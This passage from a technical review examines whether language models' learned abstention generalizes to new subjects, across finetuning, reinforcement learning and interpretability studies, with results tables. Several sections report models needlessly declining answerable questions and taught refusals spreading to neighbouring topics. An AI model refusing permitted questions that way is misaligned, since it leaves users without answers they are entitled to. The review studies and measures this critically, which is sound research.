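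An uncertain example still contains the correct answer, which the base model failed to give. By Schulman's argument, this trains the model to guess. But every such guess comes with the words "I am unsure", so the model should learn to respond to unfamiliar questions by default with a guess and a warning, which a system can treat as an abstention.

A single answer is a crude test of whether a model knows something. A variant called R-Tuning-U asks each question ten times, ranks the questions by how much the answers vary, and marks the most variable half as uncertain. It generally did better than the original R-Tuning, even though it doesn't use the reference answers to sort the questions.

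To test abstention on untouched subjects, Zhang and colleagues used MMLU and ParaRel, which is a collection of short factual questions grouped by kind of fact. They finetuned on the first half of each dataset's domains and tested on both halves. Some untouched domains may be closely related to ones used in finetuning, because cutting a list in half doesn't prevent this. Gekhman and colleagues left such domains out of their own test.

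The results are in average precision, which measures how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. For R-Tuning, the score combines the probability of the answer with the probability of the statement of certainty. To compute average precision, sort the answers from most to least confident. At each right answer, note what share of the answers so far are right, then average these shares. In the ten-question example from the section on guarantees, the right answers were in places 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which gives

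$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{5} + \frac{5}{6} + \frac{6}{8}\right) \approx 86\%$$

Each cell below gives the average precision after R-Tuning, then after ordinary finetuning on the correct answers.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, touched domains | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, untouched domains | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
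| MMLU, touched domains | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, untouched domains | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

On domains left out of finetuning, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary finetuning in four of six comparisons. On ParaRel, it lowered LLaMA-7B's score by about 3.5 points and raised LLaMA-13B's by 13. The 13-point gain is mostly due to LLaMA-13B's low score with ordinary finetuning, which was 64.12, compared with 78.08 for LLaMA-7B. Even with R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B scored slightly below the ordinarily finetuned LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-13B's gain on MMLU is more convincing, because there the two models scored about the same with ordinary finetuning. OpenLLaMA-3B's MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so they provide little evidence about abstention.

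Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call abstention a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. They base this partly on a second experiment, in which they finetuned on a mixture of five datasets and tested on HaluEval. R-Tuning again had the higher average precision. However, the question-answering part of HaluEval is built from HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets, so the test questions, though new, were probably about subjects covered in finetuning.

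### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Average precision doesn't change if every confidence score rises by the same amount. Suppose a model abstains when its score is below 0.5, and the ten answers in the example, all on a subject left out of finetuning, score between 0.6 and 0.95. The average precision is still 86%, but the model answers every question and gets 40% of them wrong. High average precision therefore shows that some threshold would work well on that subject, but not that the threshold learned on other subjects does.

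Average precision also depends on accuracy. If the scores rank the answers randomly, average precision roughly equals the share of right answers, so a model can improve it just by answering more questions correctly. The touched and untouched domains in the table above are therefore hard to compare, since their questions may differ in difficulty.

Earlier work on learned confidence found a similar gap between ranking and calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions partly generalized to new tasks, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated there. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that finetuning on about a thousand graded answers gave better uncertainty estimates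 than untrained methods, and that the estimates generalized well.

### Too many labels of one kind

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* gives a more pessimistic account of finetuning. It tests a simpler form of labelling, which keeps the model's right answers and replaces its wrong ones with an abstention message. The published scores for ChatGPT imply that the finetuned model answered 62% of the MMLU questions and got 16% of those wrong. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it answered 68% and got 18% of those wrong. When asked to detect propaganda techniques in news articles, it answered only 21% of the questions and got 40% of those wrong.

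On a fourth dataset, Knowledge Crosswords, the method made the models abstain on every question. These puzzles require several connected facts, and the models got most of the training questions wrong, so nearly all the labels were abstentions. The paper argues that methods trained on a sample of questions may not generalize to other domains. But in its main experiments, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, so this failure occurred on subjects included in finetuning. It is evidence that unbalanced labels can make a model abstain on everything, but only indirect evidence about transfer to subjects left out of finetuning.

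R-Tuning may have the same weakness, since one wrong answer is enough to mark a question as uncertain. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) proposes a more graded method called Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning. For each training question, it collects five answers from the base model, each after a different set of three solved examples. Another language model judges the answers, and the share judged correct is the knowledge score $k$. The example then gets a weight of

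$$w = \frac{5k + 1}{6}$$

in the training loss, so a fact the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never gets right. If all five answers are wrong, the training text also ends with a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer.

The main experiments finetuned Llama 3.2-3B, which had only been pretrained, on general, medical and scientific questions. The test sets left out of finetuning included RefuNQ and SelfAware, which both contain answerable and unanswerable questions. On the answerable questions in RefuNQ, R-Tuning attached "I don't know" to 73% of the correct answers, and the weighted method attached it to 20%. On SelfAware, the figures were 71% and 17%.

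These comparisons favor the new method but don't show how often a user would get a wrong answer. The last two columns below show this, calculated from the published rates assuming that every response with an "I don't know" token counts as an abstention.

| Test set | In the finetuning data? | Error if it answers everything | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 70.2% | 57% | 54% |
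| MedQA | Yes | 81.5% | 55% | 73% |
| SciQ | Yes | 37.4% | 89% | 33% |
| RefuNQ, answerable questions | No | 78.5% | 53% | 67% |
| SelfAware, answerable questions | No | 69.1% | 58% | 56% |

This is some of the better evidence for transfer. Abstention lowered the error among answers by 11 to 13 percentage points on the two new datasets, within the range of 5 to 16 points on the old ones. But a new dataset does not necessarily cover a new subject, and RefuNQ and HaluEval both contain general-knowledge questions. Also, on both new datasets, more than half of the answers the model gave without a warning were still wrong.

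On SelfAware, the model did worse than chance, attaching "I don't know" to 42% of the answerable questions and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical or speculative but use familiar words, so a model that learned to abstain on obscure facts might well fail to recognize them. On the two other datasets with both kinds of question, the model abstained more on the unanswerable ones, at 67% against 47% for RefuNQ and 67% against 50% for a set of questions about invented concepts.

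### Transfer after reinforcement learning

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether abstention learned from questions about time transfers to other questions. Its training dataset, TimeQA, includes questions such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she was unmarried. Each question comes with a document, so the model has to detect when the document contains no answer, which differs from detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

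Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models were finetuned on TimeQA and tested on SQuAD, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each cell in the table shows how many unanswerable questions the model declined, then how many answerable ones. SQuAD had 1,531 unanswerable questions, and MMLU and HellaSwag had about 240 each.

| Model | SQuAD | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before finetuning | 193 / 19 | 17 / 60 | 7 / 44 |
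| 7B, after supervised finetuning | 1,062 / 330 | 42 / 92 | 33 / 134 |
| 1.5B, before finetuning | 1,266 / 1,047 | 18 / 103 | 36 / 267 |
| 1.5B, after supervised finetuning | 1,052 / 665 | 28 / 133 | 43 / 161 |
| 1.5B, after reinforcement learning | 11 / 4 | 8 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

The 7B model's results depend on how similar the new task is to the finetuning task. SQuAD also consists of questions about a given text, and the model correctly abstained on 69% of its unanswerable questions, up from 13% before finetuning. On MMLU, correct abstentions rose only from 7% to about 17%, and needless abstentions rose as well. The 1.5B model abstained less on SQuAD after finetuning, both when it should have abstained and when it shouldn't have.

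Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstention in the 1.5B model. Zhou and colleagues describe this as overconfidence induced by the training, which is unsurprising given the reward. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a correct abstention earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0, with no penalty. If a model estimates a 30% chance that a question is unanswerable and a 20% chance that its best answer is right, abstaining has an expected reward of 0.3 and answering has an expected reward of 0.4. Answers that partly match the reference also earn some reward, which further favors guessing. Only 12.4% of the questions in the easier version of TimeQA were unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised this share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

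This result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning must harm abstention on new subjects. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so that guessing pays only above a 50% chance of being right. They then added a correction for difficulty. During training, the model answers each question eight times. If $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among the attempts that don't abstain, the correction adds

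$$1 - 2\hat p$$

to the training signal for abstaining. If one attempt is right, four are wrong and three abstain, then $\hat p = 0.2$ and abstention gets a bonus of 0.6. If all the attempts are right, it gets a penalty of 1.

Pan and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on only 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets. The correction improved abstention over the plain reward on 17 of the benchmark's 31 subsets. The abstract reports the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but in the detailed results, which cover one dataset per category, the method is best or tied for best in two of six for Llama-3.1-8B and three of six for Qwen3-8B. Those results also omit the models' scores before training, so they don't show how much any of the methods changed abstention on new subjects. The model seems to matter more than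 the training method. On questions with false premises, the five methods scored between 56 and 58 with Llama and between 70 and 80 with Qwen.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) make a cleaner before-and-after comparison in *Abstain-R1*. They finetuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 worked examples, many of which end in abstention. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, about 30% of which lacked necessary information. The reward was 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining on a solvable problem. Abstaining on an unsolvable problem earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing.

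| Test set | Unanswerable questions declined, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, same sources as the finetuning data | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-QA, new | 30.0% | 40.1% |
| SelfAware, new | 82.3% | 91.4% |

The gain on the new datasets was about a sixth of the gain on the familiar one, although SelfAware had little room for improvement. On Abstain-QA, needless abstention rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%, so the model had not simply learned to decline every question. SelfAware has no matching figure, so the higher rate there could partly reflect more abstention in general.

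### How a taught topic spreads

Finetuning can also teach a model to decline questions about a whole topic. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) uses a benchmark called SELECT to measure how far these refusals spread to related concepts. SELECT arranges 394 harmless concepts in a tree, in which "rivers" sits below "water bodies", next to "oceans" and above "the Nile". A model trained to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but it should still discuss oceans and water bodies in general. SELECT tests how precisely a model learns the boundary of a subject from examples, not whether it abstains when it lacks knowledge, since the models usually know the answers.

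For each concept, Vasisht and colleagues finetuned a separate copy of the model on 1,920 examples, a sixth of which were abstentions. The table shows how often the finetuned models abstained.

| Model | Target concept | Narrower concepts | Sibling and broader concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 86% | 78% | 29% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 90% | 85% | 41% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 82% | 76% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 78% | 22% |

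Half of the questions used to teach the models to decline were about narrower concepts, so the spread of abstention to narrower concepts is not strong evidence of generalization. A plain instruction to avoid a topic is a fairer test because it contains no examples. Given such an instruction, GPT-4o declined 98% of questions about the target concept, 69% about narrower concepts and 5% about sibling and broader concepts.

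The last column of the table shows the bigger concern for finetuning. The models declined between a fifth and two fifths of the questions they should have answered, even though five sixths of the finetuning examples showed ordinary answers about other concepts. They wrongly declined more often when the target concept was narrow than when it was broad. If the "I don't know" labels are mostly about minor athletes, as in the earlier example, finetuning might similarly make a model decline questions about athletes it knows well.

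### Questions that nobody can answer

Many of the test questions above have no answer, or none without further information. AbstentionBench includes unsolved problems, questions with false premises and requests for subjective opinions. Abstain-R1's training problems leave out a necessary condition. A model can learn to recognize many of these from their wording, as with Luo and colleagues' test questions, but the wording of a question about a footballer's birthplace doesn't show whether the model should abstain.

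A model can therefore score high on unanswerable questions and still guess constantly about ordinary facts. The SelfAware results for Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning suggest that the opposite can also happen. A single score for "out-of-domain abstention" does not distinguish these cases.

Invented entities are a partial solution, because a question about an invented town looks like a question about a real one. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 of them, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names with no exact match in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

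They also tested whether abstention on invented concepts predicts abstention on rare real ones, those with at most 15 matches in the same collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the correlation was 0.755. For common concepts, with at least 500 matches, it was only 0.322. Invented concepts are thus a reasonable stand-in for rare ones when comparing models.

They are less suitable for estimating an error rate. A correlation of 0.755 accounts for about 57% of the variation ($0.755^2 \approx 0.57$), and the two abstention rates can still differ. Some of the correlation presumably arises because certain models abstain more on everything. The model may also know a rare concept, in which case abstaining is a mistake. Two human raters found the invented entities less specific than rare real ones, which may make the invented ones easier to recognize.

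The wording of the question also had a large effect. Six widely used models wrongly accepted an invented concept 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33% of the time when asked what it meant. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted 5% of the invented entities in the first case and 62% in the second at its low reasoning setting. A model can apparently have the information it needs to abstain but fail to use it when the question presupposes that the concept exists.

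### Small models and frontier models

Nearly all the evidence on transfer comes from small models. R-Tuning tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the other finetuning experiments on new datasets used models with 1.5 to 8 billion. Larger models might represent their own uncertainty in a more general way, which would help transfer. But size alone doesn't reliably improve abstention. In Jung and Gonen's tests, Qwen3-14B hallucinated on 16% of the questions about the location of an invented entity or event, and Qwen3-32B did so on 43%. Llama 3's rate rose from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion.

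Results for frontier models show how they behave after all their training, but not which examples caused the behavior. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on 29% to 36% of questions about invented entities, depending on the question type. Pan and colleagues compared three newer models on questions that call for abstention, but they seem to have used at most a few dozen questions per category.

| Share of such questions declined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
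|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| The information may be out of date | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| The premise is false | 56% | 59% | 67% |

All three models did well on questions that nobody knows the answer to, where the question itself gives a strong clue that the model should abstain. They did much worse on questions involving out-of-date information, where a model has to recognize a limit of its own knowledge. No model was best in every category.

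On ordinary closed-book facts, the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 28% of all questions and abstained on about 1%. This rough estimate assumes that the model's accuracy of 71% and its score of 0.43 come from the same set of answers. The models in these comparisons date from 2025 and are no longer at the frontier.

### A decisive test

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement by combining precautions that the existing studies took separately. R-Tuning's ParaRel split comes closest, because it held out whole domains, but its main results don't report separate abstention rates for known and unknown facts. A stricter version would go as follows:

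1. Choose a few dozen kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, company founders and book authors. Put half of them in the finetuning data and hold out the rest, after dropping any that are closely related to a touched kind.
2. Ask the base model every question many times, as in SliCK, and label each fact known or unknown. Report facts that the model gets right only occasionally as a separate group.
3. Finetune on touched kinds only, with correct answers for known facts and "I don't know" for unknown ones. Finetune a second copy with the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, as Kang and colleagues did.
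4. Test both copies on the held-out kinds with no further adjustment of the threshold. For every kind, report the answer rate on known facts, the answer rate on unknown facts and the error among answers.

The two answer rates matter because opposite failures can look alike in a summary score. Suppose that half of the questions about each kind of fact are unknown to the model, that it always gets known facts right when it answers, and that it always gets unknown ones wrong. It might then produce these invented results:

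| Kind of fact | Known facts answered | Unknown facts answered | Overall answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces (touched) | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Company founders (untouched) | 90% | 80% | 85% | 47% |
| Book authors (untouched) | 20% | 2% | 11% | 9% |

On questions about founders, the model guesses again. On questions about authors, its error among answers is slightly lower than on the touched kind, but only because it declines four fifths of the questions it could have answered. Averaging the two untouched kinds would hide both problems. Averages can hide such differences in real tests too. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* reports that Mistral-7B abstained less on questions about 2023 elections in Africa and Asia than on questions about elections elsewhere, although it was supposed to decline all of them.

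Separate rates also correct for differences in difficulty between subjects. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, a model that answered every question would make few errors about which country a place is in and many about birthplaces, without having learned anything about abstention.

A further control would repeat the experiment on two base models trained on different text, using held-out facts that only one of them knows. This would show whether a model abstains because it lacks the knowledge or because the question looks obscure. If abstention depends on the model's own knowledge, each model should answer the questions about facts it knows and decline the rest. If it depends on the wording or the fame of the subject, both models will tend to decline the same questions.

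The test would need enough questions about each kind of fact to give a useful bound. By the earlier calculation, a 5% limit requires 59 answers without a mistake, which is practical for a few dozen kinds. Most of a model's subjects would still be untested, but if abstention worked on every held-out kind, we would have much better reason to expect it to work on the others.

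## Internal signals of what a model knows

Finetuning on a tiny fraction of what a model knows could still change how it responds on every subject. Suppose pretraining has already produced an internal signal that is strong when the model can recall facts about something and weak when it can't. Finetuning would then only have to connect a weak signal to the words "I don't know". A few thousand examples about athletes might be enough, and the connection would also work for questions about chemists and rivers. Tests of the models' answers gave mixed results on whether abstention transfers between subjects, so several groups have looked for the signal directly.

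### Features for known and unknown entities

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates such a list $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

For any given token, most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero. Researchers call the directions $d_j$ features, and many of them have a recognizable meaning. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, an open Google model that at this stage had only been pretrained. They searched for features that distinguish entities the model knows from those it doesn't:

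1. Collect nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata.
2. Ask the model for attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity is known if at least two answers are right and unknown if all are wrong. Discard the rest.
3. For each feature $j$ and entity type $t$, compute the share of unknown names on which the feature is active, $f^{\text{unk}}_{j,t}$, and the same share for known names, $f^{\text{kn}}_{j,t}$.
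4. Choose the feature whose worst result across the four types is best:

$$\arg\max_j \min_t \left( f^{\text{unk}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{kn}}_{j,t} \right)$$

The last step favors general features, because a feature that is active on unknown songs but not on unknown cities scores near zero. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top feature for unknown entities was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song. A matching feature for known entities was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine".

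Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect abstention in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added the unknown-entity direction to its activations. The 2-billion-parameter model normally declined only some of these questions, but it declined almost all of them when the direction was added, for all four entity types. When they instead changed the weights so that no layer could write to this direction, abstention fell sharply. As a control, they added random features from the same autoencoder.

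Google's finetuning data for Gemma 2 included examples that encourage abstention. Since features from the base model control abstention in the chat model, finetuning probably connected abstention to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, finetuning on examples about unknown players should also make the model abstain more on unknown cities.

The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't show which subjects Google's examples covered, and these may have included all four types. It also required a strong intervention, adding a direction about twice as large as the activations. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

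A feature that can trigger abstention on every topic may not do so in ordinary use. An earlier Gemma chat model declined nearly every question about players, but answered enough questions about films, cities and songs for Ferrando and colleagues to study its mistakes. When they asked the Gemma 2 chat model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### Abstention by default

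*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. The Anthropic researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing the features in the real model.

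Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognize the name. Without the usual chat formatting, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". With the formatting, it apologized and wrote that it had no definitive record of such a person. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features common to all chat prompts seem to activate this group, so abstention appears to be the default. When the prompt was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport.

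This arrangement would help with subjects that finetuning left out. The model wouldn't need examples of abstention about unknown botanists, because the default would stay in place when the model didn't recognize a botanist's name. It would make mistakes when it suppressed the default without knowing the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example of such a mistake. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

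The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. The interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

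The Karpathy error points to a general problem with using recognition as a guide to knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues considered up to six attributes of each film and classified the film as known if the model got at least two right. A model could therefore get four of six questions wrong about a "known" film. They also looked for a signal tied to the particular question by comparing activations just before right and wrong answers. They found one, but it was far from reliable. The best general feature in the earlier Gemma chat model ranked a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one 73% of the time.

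Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how much familiar names contribute to wrong answers. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use this association to say, correctly, that he worked there, or to say, wrongly, that he was born there. They asked LLaMA-3-8B to complete 12,293 factual statements, then prevented it from using the subject's name when it produced its answer and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if this change was larger than the average change for right answers, and an unassociated error otherwise.

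The model gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows how well three signals separated each kind of error from right answers, measured as the chance that the signal correctly ranks a random pair of one right answer and one error.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 65% | 91% |
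| Activations at the last token before the answer | 69% | 93% |
| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Their definition of associated errors explains some of the difference, because it selects errors that resemble right answers in one respect. But associated errors and right answers also overlapped in measurements that the definition doesn't use, such as the strength of the activations at the subject's name.

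They then finetuned the model on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 unassociated errors relabelled as abstentions. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So when the model relied on its associations, it abstained no more often on questions it got wrong than on questions it got right. Training on associated errors instead barely helped, as the model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

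Associated errors are more common for popular subjects. In the group whose Wikipedia pages get the most views, 52% of the model's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If the abstention rates above applied to this group, finetuning would reduce the error rate among answers from 48% to about 31%. But associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, would rise from 29% of the mistakes to 62%.

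### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Even when a model has a usable signal, it may answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They looked at the scores (logits) that a model gives to every possible first token of its response. Seventeen tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", count as the start of an abstention, and all others as the start of an answer. The margin is the difference between the best score in each group:

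$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \text{answering}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \text{abstaining}} z_t(x)$$

If the top answering token has a score of 14 and the top abstaining token has 11, the margin is +3 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin 81% of the time. On average, the margin still favored answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma-3 4B. But the Qwen model's margin also favored abstaining on 45% of the answerable questions.

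To find where the preference arises, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that each component of a model adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the scores. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The procedure leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches an adjustable gate to each of several dozen promising components. Setting a gate to 0 switches its component off, and setting it to 1 leaves the component fully on.

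1. Train the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Continue training with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stay closed are labelled "abstention-promoting".
3. Return to the result of step 1 and train with pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stay open are labelled "commitment-promoting".

Components that only follow the pressure are irrelevant. The Commit-Abstain Circuit consists of the remaining components that get the same label in at least eight of ten runs. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Summing only these components' contributions gave the correct sign for the margin 88% of the time.

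Nguyen and colleagues argue that models build up a preference for answering in earlier layers and correct it too late and too weakly. On unanswerable questions, the cumulative preference moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, the preference for answering then dropped sharply. Strengthening the correction doesn't solve the problem. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they leaned towards declining from 32.0% to 41.5%.

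The labels for the two groups are less convincing than the timing. The gates depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, regardless of whether it favors answering or abstaining. In an example from the paper, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labeled abstention-promoting, even though it favors answering on both. Removing the commitment-promoting components should also make the model answer less often, but 31.7% of questions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. These components seem to carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them destroys the distinction.

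### A policy that reads the circuit

That information is useful even if the labels are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to read the contributions of the 16 to 64 components in a model's circuit and predict whether a question is answerable. Its decision accuracy, the share of questions on which it correctly chose whether to answer or abstain, averaged 81.4% on the three original benchmarks, 12.2 percentage points higher than using the sign of the margin. The share of answerable questions left unanswered fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network that read the same number of components from outside the circuit did about as well as the margin alone, so the choice of components mattered.

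They also tested the policy, without further training, on two new benchmarks, HotpotQA and SelfAware, and added two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The policy beat the margin in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 6.9 points.

| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | In the policy's training data? | Accuracy of the margin | Accuracy of the policy |
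|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Unsolved problems, future events | Yes | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage lacks the answer | Yes | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | Yes | 70.4% | 77.4% |
| HotpotQA | Misleading passages replace the necessary ones | No | 87.0% | 91.6% |
| SelfAware | No definite answer exists | No | 67.0% | 76.1% |

More than half of the original improvement came from KUQ, where a question's wording often reveals that it has no answer. The new benchmarks also resemble the old ones. SelfAware has the same kind of unanswerable question as KUQ, and HotpotQA, like MuSiQue, leaves out evidence for questions that combine several facts. The results show that the improvement transfers to new datasets, but provide little evidence that it transfers to new reasons for abstaining.

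Nguyen and colleagues note that they don't study wrong answers to answerable questions. If a model has never learned where a minor footballer was born, the question still counts as answerable, so letting the model guess is scored as a correct decision. High decision accuracy therefore doesn't show that few of the model's answers are wrong.

### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

A model can also have an internal signal for the correct answer and still answer wrongly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA questions. They called the correct answer readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. In a substantial fraction of failures, the correct token was readable but the model output a different one.

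They then edited the model's final activations to raise support for the correct token to a level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made the correct token the top choice in most failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a trace of the right answer doesn't mean that the model can produce it, and SliCK tests whether it can. The edit isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the correct answer.

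### Selecting abstention examples by internal state

Internal signals can also help to choose the finetuning data. R-Tuning's labels treat a lucky guess as knowledge and a badly formatted answer as ignorance. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove such cases with a method called GeoDe, short for geometric denoising. They applied it to two instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters:

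1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a linear probe to predict from its activations whether each answer will be right. The probe has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$.
2. For every other training question, compute the signed distance of its activations $x$ from the probe's boundary:

$$d(x) = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

3. Keep the quarter of the questions that lie farthest from the boundary on either side. If $d$ is positive, the training target is the correct answer. If it is negative, the target is "I don't know".
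4. Finetune the model on these examples.

The discarded questions are the ambiguous ones. On the 10% of questions nearest the boundary, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones less than 60% of the time, which is close to guessing.

An and colleagues tested the finetuned models on TriviaQA and three other datasets. Their reliability score combines how well a model answers questions it knew before finetuning with how well it declines to answer the others, and a perfect model would score 100. These are the results when the probe reads the activations just before the answer.

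| Test set | Llama 3, R-Tuning | Llama 3, GeoDe | Qwen3, R-Tuning | Qwen3, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in the finetuning data) | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe did better in every case, and for Llama 3 the improvement was larger on the new datasets than on TriviaQA. The differences are modest, though, and part of the gain doesn't require internal states. An and colleagues also tried keeping only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. For Qwen3, this simpler filter gave a little under half of GeoDe's improvement on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

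GeoDe may be weakest on familiar names. If the probe detects recall rather than truth, as the results of Cheang and colleagues suggest, some questions about famous people will lie far on the "known" side even though the model lacks the answer. GeoDe would then train the model to give a correct answer it doesn't know, which by Schulman's argument teaches it to guess. It would fit this explanation that An and colleagues found the Qwen3 model finetuned with GeoDe declined 94.5% of questions about synthetic entities but only 67.6% of questions with false premises about real things. They suggest that familiar entities make models overconfident, although the two sets also contain different kinds of questions.

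### Why a shared signal gives no error bound

Suppose the best case for transfer is true, so that a model has one recognition signal for all subjects and answers exactly when it recognizes the entity in the question. If it then gives a right answer exactly when it knows the fact, its error among answers on any subject is

$$1 - P(\text{fact known} \mid \text{entity recognized})$$

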